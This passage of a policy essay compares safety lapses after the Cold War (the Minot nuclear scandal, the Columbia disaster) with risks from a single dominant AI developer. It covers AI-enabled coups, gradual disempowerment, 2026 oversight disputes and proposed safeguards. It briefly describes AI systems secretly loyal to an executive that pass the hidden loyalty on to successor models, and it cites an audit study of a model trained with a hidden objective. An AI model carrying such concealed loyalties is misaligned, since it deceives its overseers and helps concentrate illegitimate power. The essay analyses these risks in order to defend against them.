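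The end of the Cold War was probably only part of the explanation. The Air Force was also cutting staff and using its bombers in Iraq, the Balkans and Afghanistan, though some of those wars might not have happened if the Soviet Union had still existed to oppose them. The Navy lost the same rival but did better. Schlesinger's second review, of the whole Pentagon, found a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials, but Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports that the Navy had remained a credible steward of its weapons. One Navy organisation had managed its submarine missiles since 1957, with little change in its structure or duties, whereas the Air Force had broken up its nearest equivalent within a year of the Soviet collapse.

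Attention to nuclear safety returned after the Minot scandal, though not always in a useful form. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, describes a review about three and a half years later that found progress and some serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections.

### NASA without the Soviets

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames problems in NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and traces some of those problems to the end of the Cold War. Competition with the Soviet Union had been the main political reason for sending Americans into space, and no equally strong reason replaced it. NASA could no longer get larger budgets, but it kept its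 ambitions, including an expensive space station.

Between 1993 and 2002 NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power. The shuttle's budget lost about 40% over roughly the same period, partly because NASA had to cover the space station's extra costs from the part of its budget that also funded the shuttle. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA also handed some responsibility for safety to a private contractor.

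NASA had also begun to trust the shuttle too much. In 1995 a panel of advisers called it "mature and reliable" and recommended a smaller safety organisation. NASA's own safety advisers warned that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, an engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Bill Clinton to object to the plan to end the system in which a NASA team and a contractor team checked each other's work.

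Foam was a good example of this complacency. Under the original design, the tank was not supposed to shed any debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually accept something that is not supposed to happen. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in which the Board compares Columbia with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, so the Board's use of her idea does not independently support it.

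NASA was also still in a hurry, although it was not racing anyone. To win back the confidence of the White House and Congress, it had promised to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials denied applying undue pressure, but the Board believed the workers, some of whom feared for safety.

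The Board's own evidence suggests that the end of the Cold War mattered less than its summary implies. In 2002 dollars, NASA's budget fell from $24.7 billion in 1965 to $10.1 billion in 1975, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, and had recovered to $17.1 billion by 1993. NASA had already won the race to the Moon, so the rivalry had become a much weaker argument for spending. NASA also lost Challenger during the Cold War, after similar failures that included pressure to fly more often and disregard for earlier signs of damage.

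The shuttle's record did not get worse either. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, 88 flights later. Two accidents are too few to show a trend in either direction. The Board's evidence of smaller budgets, fewer staff and weaker checks is much stronger than any evidence that the shuttle became more dangerous after 1991.

### Less pressure, less attention

The end of a rivalry therefore reduces the pressure to do dangerous things, such as flying armed bombers around the clock. It can also reduce the money and attention people devote to doing dangerous things carefully.

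Suppose an air force moves nuclear weapons 1,000 times a year and makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 movements, or once every ten years on average. After its rival collapses, it makes only 200 movements a year, but its crews become twice as likely to make a mistake on each one. It can then expect a mistake every 25 years, which is still an improvement. If the crews instead became ten times as likely to make a mistake, it could expect one every five years, making it less safe than before the collapse.

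American nuclear weapons probably became safer overall because the number of hazardous operations fell so far. The shuttle gained much less from the first effect. NASA flew it about six times a year between 1988 and 2003, slightly more often than before Challenger, and had its own reasons to keep to a schedule. The simplest race model includes only the first effect and predicts full precautions once no rival remains.

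### What this suggests about a surviving AI developer

After consolidation, an AI developer would probably be under less pressure to rush, but it would not stop using its technology the way the Air Force stopped its alert flights. Those flights earned no money, whereas customers pay for AI, so a company without rivals would want to sell more of it, in more places, which might create more chances for error. In this respect AI is closer to the shuttle. NASA had no competitors at home but was still under pressure from Congress, and an AI company without rivals could face the same kind of pressure from investors waiting for a promised product.

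A dominant AI company would probably have less trouble funding safety work than NASA did, because it could pay for the work out of its sales, while NASA depended on politicians who had lost interest. The company would still have to choose to do the work, and some kinds would be easier to neglect than others. Customers complain when a model gives bad answers, so the company would keep fixing those. Cutting protection against foreign spies would look like an obvious way to save money once the main rival state had dropped out, although criminals might still want to steal the model. Government testing would also be vulnerable to cuts, because Washington set up much of it out of concern about what foreign adversaries could do with AI.

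A defeated competitor could also become a danger, as the Soviet arsenal did after the Soviet Union collapsed. If a large Chinese laboratory went bankrupt, someone would have to secure its unreleased models, and its engineers would need other work. The United States might then have good reason to pay for the laboratory's security, despite having competed with it for years.

The comparison with AI is weak in at least two ways. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons after 1991, so American officers always had some reason to take their own seriously, while an AI developer that nobody could match might have less reason to be careful. Nuclear weapons also change slowly. The Defense Science Board saw "little mystery" in what the Air Force needed to do, because the old procedures had worked for decades. AI systems change within months, so a company that only kept up its old precautions would soon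 be using them on systems they did not suit. Losing interest in safety research could therefore do more harm in AI than it did in the Air Force.

On the other hand, much of the trouble at Minot came from people skipping a dull task they had done many times. Software doesn't skip steps out of boredom, so an AI company could automate many of its checks if it could trust the system doing them.

The Navy's record suggests that attention to safety can survive the loss of a rival if one organisation has safety as its main job and keeps its staff and standing. An AI company or a government could set up a similar testing team, which would also need the power to stop a release. The Air Force's advisers described its problem accurately for twelve years, but they could only recommend changes, and the Air Force did not act on their advice until after it had misplaced six warheads.

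## Who could restrain AI power once no rival is left

An AI developer without rivals could ignore good advice for years, as the Air Force did, unless someone had the power to make it follow that advice. Who might have that power depends partly on how the rivalry ended.

### What each ending leaves behind

The top American companies are now within months of one another, but a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains how a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability if AI greatly speeds up AI research. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully automates its own development would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. If one developer won outright, police forces, auditors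 and armies might have to rely on that developer's AI for protection against the same AI.

*AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, considers whether such a project could become a world government in practice. It also acknowledges that competitors might soon catch up. Davidson and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The cost of building a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold each year, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. A system that needs 900 units of computing power today would need 100 in two years. The losers could therefore reach the winner's present level fairly cheaply, unless the winner had bought up the chips, sabotaged its competitors or lobbied for limits on them.

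A domestic merger would leave American customers and engineers with no rival project at home to switch to, though China could still threaten sabotage if it were still competing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to transfer most of one company's computing power to another. A committee of officials and company leaders then makes every decision that matters to national security. The government would be the project's customer, partner and regulator at once.

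Under an agreement, two governments would hold the strongest systems, and each could restrain the other by threatening to withdraw. That threat is credible only if each keeps enough chips and staff to start again, so preserving this check would also make the race easy to resume. But neither government would have much reason to object to what the other did to its own citizens.

If China dropped out, several American companies would still compete with one another. Other countries would lose a supplier, though they could keep running any Chinese open-weight models they had already downloaded. China would still have its engineers and factories, so a new source of chips or a change of policy could bring it back.

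| How the rivalry ends | Who holds the strongest systems | Outside restraint that remains | How easily rivalry could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical victory | One developer, perhaps with its government | Little, if others depend on its AI for defence | Hard if the winner blocks others, otherwise possible within years |
| Domestic merger | One national project | Foreign rivals, if any can keep up | At home, only if the government allows it |
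| Agreement | Two governments, or a joint laboratory | Each party's power to leave | Easy if both keep chips and staff |
| A rival's exit | Several companies in one country | Domestic competitors, suppliers of chips and machines | Moderately easy, since skills and factories survive |

After a technical victory or a merger, a country's own citizens, courts and legislature would have to do most of the restraining. In the past, they could restrain rulers partly because rulers needed them.

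### Why rulers used to need their people

European kings' bargains with parliaments over war taxes were part of a wider pattern. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers gave their subjects rights largely as a by-product of war. A ruler could take men, money and food by force, but people hid their grain, evaded taxes and rebelled, so it was often easier to offer them something in return, such as a court that would hear their complaints.

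Mass armies extended the bargain to people who had little to tax. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men who had served in the war from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was conscripting men of that age for Vietnam. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a similar pattern in taxation. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they studied twenty countries over two centuries and concluded that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when they were also conscripting large armies. People argued that a state that conscripted poor men's sons should also tax the rich more. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Extending the vote by itself had much less effect on taxes on the rich.

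People have also gained rights without the pressure of war, as when New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. And rivalry between states did not always make rulers bargain with their citizens. Tilly observed that after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union armed and financed many new states, whose armies could grow powerful without their rulers needing much from their own citizens. An outside enemy therefore helped citizens only if their ruler depended on them for the means to fight. Scheve and Stasavage thought this dependence was already fading, because modern weapons had reduced the need for mass armies.

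### If AI supplies the soldiers, officials and taxes

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could end the bargain. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes three things that states get from people and could get from machines instead. Citizens pay taxes on what they earn, but AI could produce most of the income. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but AI systems might do neither. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law, and AI could take over much of that work too. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

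Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes for a year, the government loses $30 billion. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wage taxes bring in only $10 billion, the same strike costs the government $5 billion, and AI may do the strikers' work.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares such a government to a state that depends on oil revenue. A state that taxes its citizens' work gains from building schools, whereas one that earns its income from oil mainly needs wells, pipelines and guards. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share from AI companies moves closer to the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). They expect AI's effect to be stronger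 than oil's, because oil states know that their oil will run out and still need people to run them.

All of this could happen while the rivalry continues. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the main reasons governments would hand work over to AI, since a country that kept human soldiers and officials on principle might fall behind one that did not. Drago and Laine add that a government might fall behind if it taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024), which argues that states can survive only if their social systems let them compete with other states. Bronze weapons were scarce, so a small elite that owned them could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. AI might concentrate power again, which would give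 a frightened government more reason to adopt it quickly.

The argument that a foreign rival protects people at home has a serious problem, because a frightened government might have to bargain only with the companies that supplied its machines.

### Norway, Oman and organised opposition

Oil has not ruined every country that found it. Norway, which was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, put its oil income into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that countries with relatively strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that others suffered. The link between oil and dictatorship is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil income to make them less democratic. If they are right, many oil states are autocratic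 for older reasons, and the comparison with AI is weaker.

Autocrats also differ in how well they provide for their people, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one man ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's ruler a reason to win support through public services.

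Drago and Laine accept this history but doubt that it would help people under an AI-powered autocracy. A ruler who had spent money out of fear could stop once AI surveillance made a revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine put more faith in democratic institutions that exist before the technology arrives, as in Norway, and in developing AI that helps people stay economically useful. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because its government still needed Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax offices while the oil money came in.

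Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing power step by step without much resistance. He points out that people act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them could organise against it first. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it.

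He is right that this outcome isn't inevitable, but opposition also has to succeed, and its chances depend on timing. Workers can threaten a strike while employers still need them, and soldiers can refuse orders while they still hold the weapons. Rights that people secure before AI can replace them may last, especially if courts and opposing parties have their own means of enforcing those rights, but rights demanded afterwards would depend much more on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

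### How a small group could seize power

Losing bargaining power gradually is one danger, but Davidson and colleagues describe a faster one, in which a few people, or even one, use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

Today even a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year. If AI systems that obeyed the president had held those posts, there would have been no resignations to cause that outcry.

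Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could openly fill the government and armed forces with systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Someone inside an AI project, most likely a senior executive, could build systems that seem to serve everyone but secretly work for that person, and those systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the AI they helped develop. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to outwit everyone else, even if no army had adopted AI.

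The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy and hacking. The first two routes also depend on governments relying heavily on it. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would want to try or how likely an attempt would be. They also acknowledge evidence against growing concentration. Between 2000 and 2020, four groups trained the most expensive models in one dataset, but more than twenty have done so since. They still expect rising costs and faster progress to reduce the number of groups at the frontier.

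Foreign rivalry could raise or lower the risk of a coup. Fear of an enemy could lead an army to adopt AI before anyone had checked whom it would obey, and it gives a leader an excuse for secrecy. But a foreign government might try to expose or sabotage a project that was becoming too powerful. Competitors at home are probably more useful against a coup, because their experts can examine one another's systems and their customers can buy from somebody else.

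### One Western project or several

Some American officials and researchers want to combine the leading companies into a single national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with leaving several projects in place. With one project, American companies would no longer race each other. Pooling their chips might also extend the US lead over China, leaving more time to pause when the systems became dangerous. The government could assign its best security experts to protect a single set of models.

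Each advantage has a drawback. China might respond by combining its own companies or by trying harder to steal the American model. A large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and if its purpose was to beat China, politicians would find it hard to let the project pause. A single project would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world might get them late or not at all.

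The 2013 race model illustrates how much might depend on China's response. Suppose the leading company is 0.1 ahead of a domestic competitor and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, and each competitor has an enmity of 0.8. The domestic competitor holds the leader's safety level down to 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. A merger with that competitor raises the level to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If an alarmed China then halves the gap to 0.2, the level falls to 0.25, which is still higher than before the merger. The gap would have to shrink to less than 0.1 for the leader to end up less careful than before. Domestic regulation could achieve some of the same improvement without a merger.

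Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. If there were only one project, perhaps nobody outside it would know enough to detect a hidden loyalty, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. The government could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by limiting what the project could spend on lobbying and media. But a later government could cancel these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the balance very unclear. Davidson and Hadshar worked on both this comparison and *AI-Enabled Coups*, so neither publication independently supports the other.

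Planned Obsolescence points out that keeping several companies equal would also keep the race between them close, making AI development less safe, and that no government could easily do it. The best number of projects therefore depends on whether one fears an accident or a coup more, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely either is.

### How domestic checks performed in 2026

The United States still had several leading AI companies in 2026, along with working courts and elections. This makes the year a fairly easy test of domestic checks, which would face a harder one against a sole developer.

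#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

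Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one supply chain risk designation unlawful. The judge saw it as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude as a security risk of the kind the law covers. According to the law firm, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was such a risk.

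That reasoning could apply to every AI developer, since they can all influence their own models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign that they are hostile, and that the department skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress had required. The full court may be receptive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks a rehearing likely.

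The national security claim clearly helped the government in the Washington court, though it did not decide the case in San Francisco. The Pentagon said it was worried that a supplier could interfere with its systems. That concern did not depend on China, and the Pentagon could raise it even after every foreign rival had gone.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect a company from punishment for refusing certain uses. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department can buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions. Competition between suppliers, which protects ordinary customers, weakens a supplier's power to refuse the government. A sole developer's refusal would be much harder to get around, but it would also give the government a strong reason to take over the developer.

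#### Regulators and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

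The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make companies explain themselves, and it can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. Its powers concern unfair and deceptive business practices, so they apply more readily to a product on sale than to a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. They would be even less useful against a government that abused AI. President Trump dismissed both of the agency's Democratic commissioners in 2025, and an agency whose leaders fear dismissal by the president is unlikely to investigate his conduct. A national project could also invoke national security to keep the FTC out.

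Congress has broader powers. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to the newsletter Transformer in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), but Trump would still have to sign it unless two thirds of each house voted to override him. Congress can also refuse to fund a programme or attach conditions to the money. Medieval parliaments used the same power, but it would work less well on a project that could fund itself from sales.

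Secrecy could weaken Congress more than a veto could. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war spending, began asking about factories that belonged to the Manhattan Project. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked him to stop, and he did. Most members of Congress learned what they had been paying for only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. A secret AI project might also finish its work before more than a few legislators knew enough to object.

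#### Employees who object

Safety staff know things that courts and legislators do not. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk.

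On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but the researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement.

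An employee who resigns can alert the public but can no longer object from the inside. None of these departures gave anybody the power to stop a model. They might still have hurt the companies, because a researcher with rare skills can take those skills to a competitor. If only one developer remained, researchers who left would have no comparable employer to join, and once AI did most of the research, losing them might not hurt the company. OpenAI cited confidentiality, not national security, as its reason for the dismissals. In a secret government project, an employee who gave the same kind of information to an outsider might face prison instead of dismissal.

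### Safeguards for a sole leader

If these checks are only moderately strong now, a country that expected to end up with a single AI developer would need to add more checks before that happened. The main proposals are to share control with allies, let outsiders inspect the project, and set limits in advance on how its AI can be used.

#### Sharing control with allies

Davidson and colleagues suggest an international agreement like the one Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in Quebec in 1943. The Quebec agreement created a joint committee of Americans, Britons and a Canadian to oversee work on the atomic bomb, and neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945.

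In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Most of its members did not know the agreement existed. By early 1948 Britain had given up its right of consent. The war was over, the Americans had the bomb, and they no longer needed much from Britain. This fits the earlier point that victors bind themselves mainly while they need others. Today's allies might do better if they kept control of something essential, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips.

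Forethought has also studied a model based on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States held 61% of the votes, so the other members could not outvote it, but it needed support from some of them for major decisions. A similar rule for AI would give allies a veto without letting them outvote the leading country. But Intelsat sold telephone and television links, so the United States had less to gain from breaking its rules than it might with a system that promised military dominance. Allied governments might also care more about their own access to AI than about how Washington treated Americans.

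#### Inspection by outsiders

An auditor can look for both carelessness and hidden loyalties. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Outside auditors would therefore need much deeper access than ordinary customers have, similar to that of the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit.

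Auditing is a weaker safeguard when only one project leads. Auditors need tools as good as the systems they inspect, and the best tools would come from the project itself. If its AI were secretly loyal to an executive, the AI that helped with the audit might be too. Davidson and colleagues want auditors, legislators from all major parties and safety institutes to have their own access to the strongest systems. Auditors would also need income that the project did not control, and employees who spoke to them would need legal protection.

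#### Limits that nobody can remove alone

A developer can also train its AI to obey the law, refuse to help anyone seize power, and refuse to insert hidden loyalties into its successors. Davidson and colleagues would also prevent any single person from commanding enough military AI to carry out a coup, require several officials to approve large operations, and have the armed forces buy from more than one supplier. Those suppliers would have to use AI from different developers, or one compromised model could end up in all their products.

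Rules like these are easy to get around if they are vague. An AI cannot "follow the law" when the president and a court disagree about what the law requires, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose interpretation counts. The person a rule restrains may also be able to change it, so Davidson and colleagues want changes to require several people's agreement and security measures to work even against a chief executive. Such rules could slow urgent military decisions, and a government would be more willing to accept that delay once it no longer faced a strong rival.

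The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how easily a limit can fail when only one company insists on it. Anthropic asked for two restrictions on a single contract, and the government looked for other suppliers and labelled the company a risk. If Congress wrote the same two restrictions into law, they would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. A later Congress could repeal them, but only openly and with enough votes. The law would also depend on judges willing to enforce it against claims of national security, and on officers or machines that would obey the judges.
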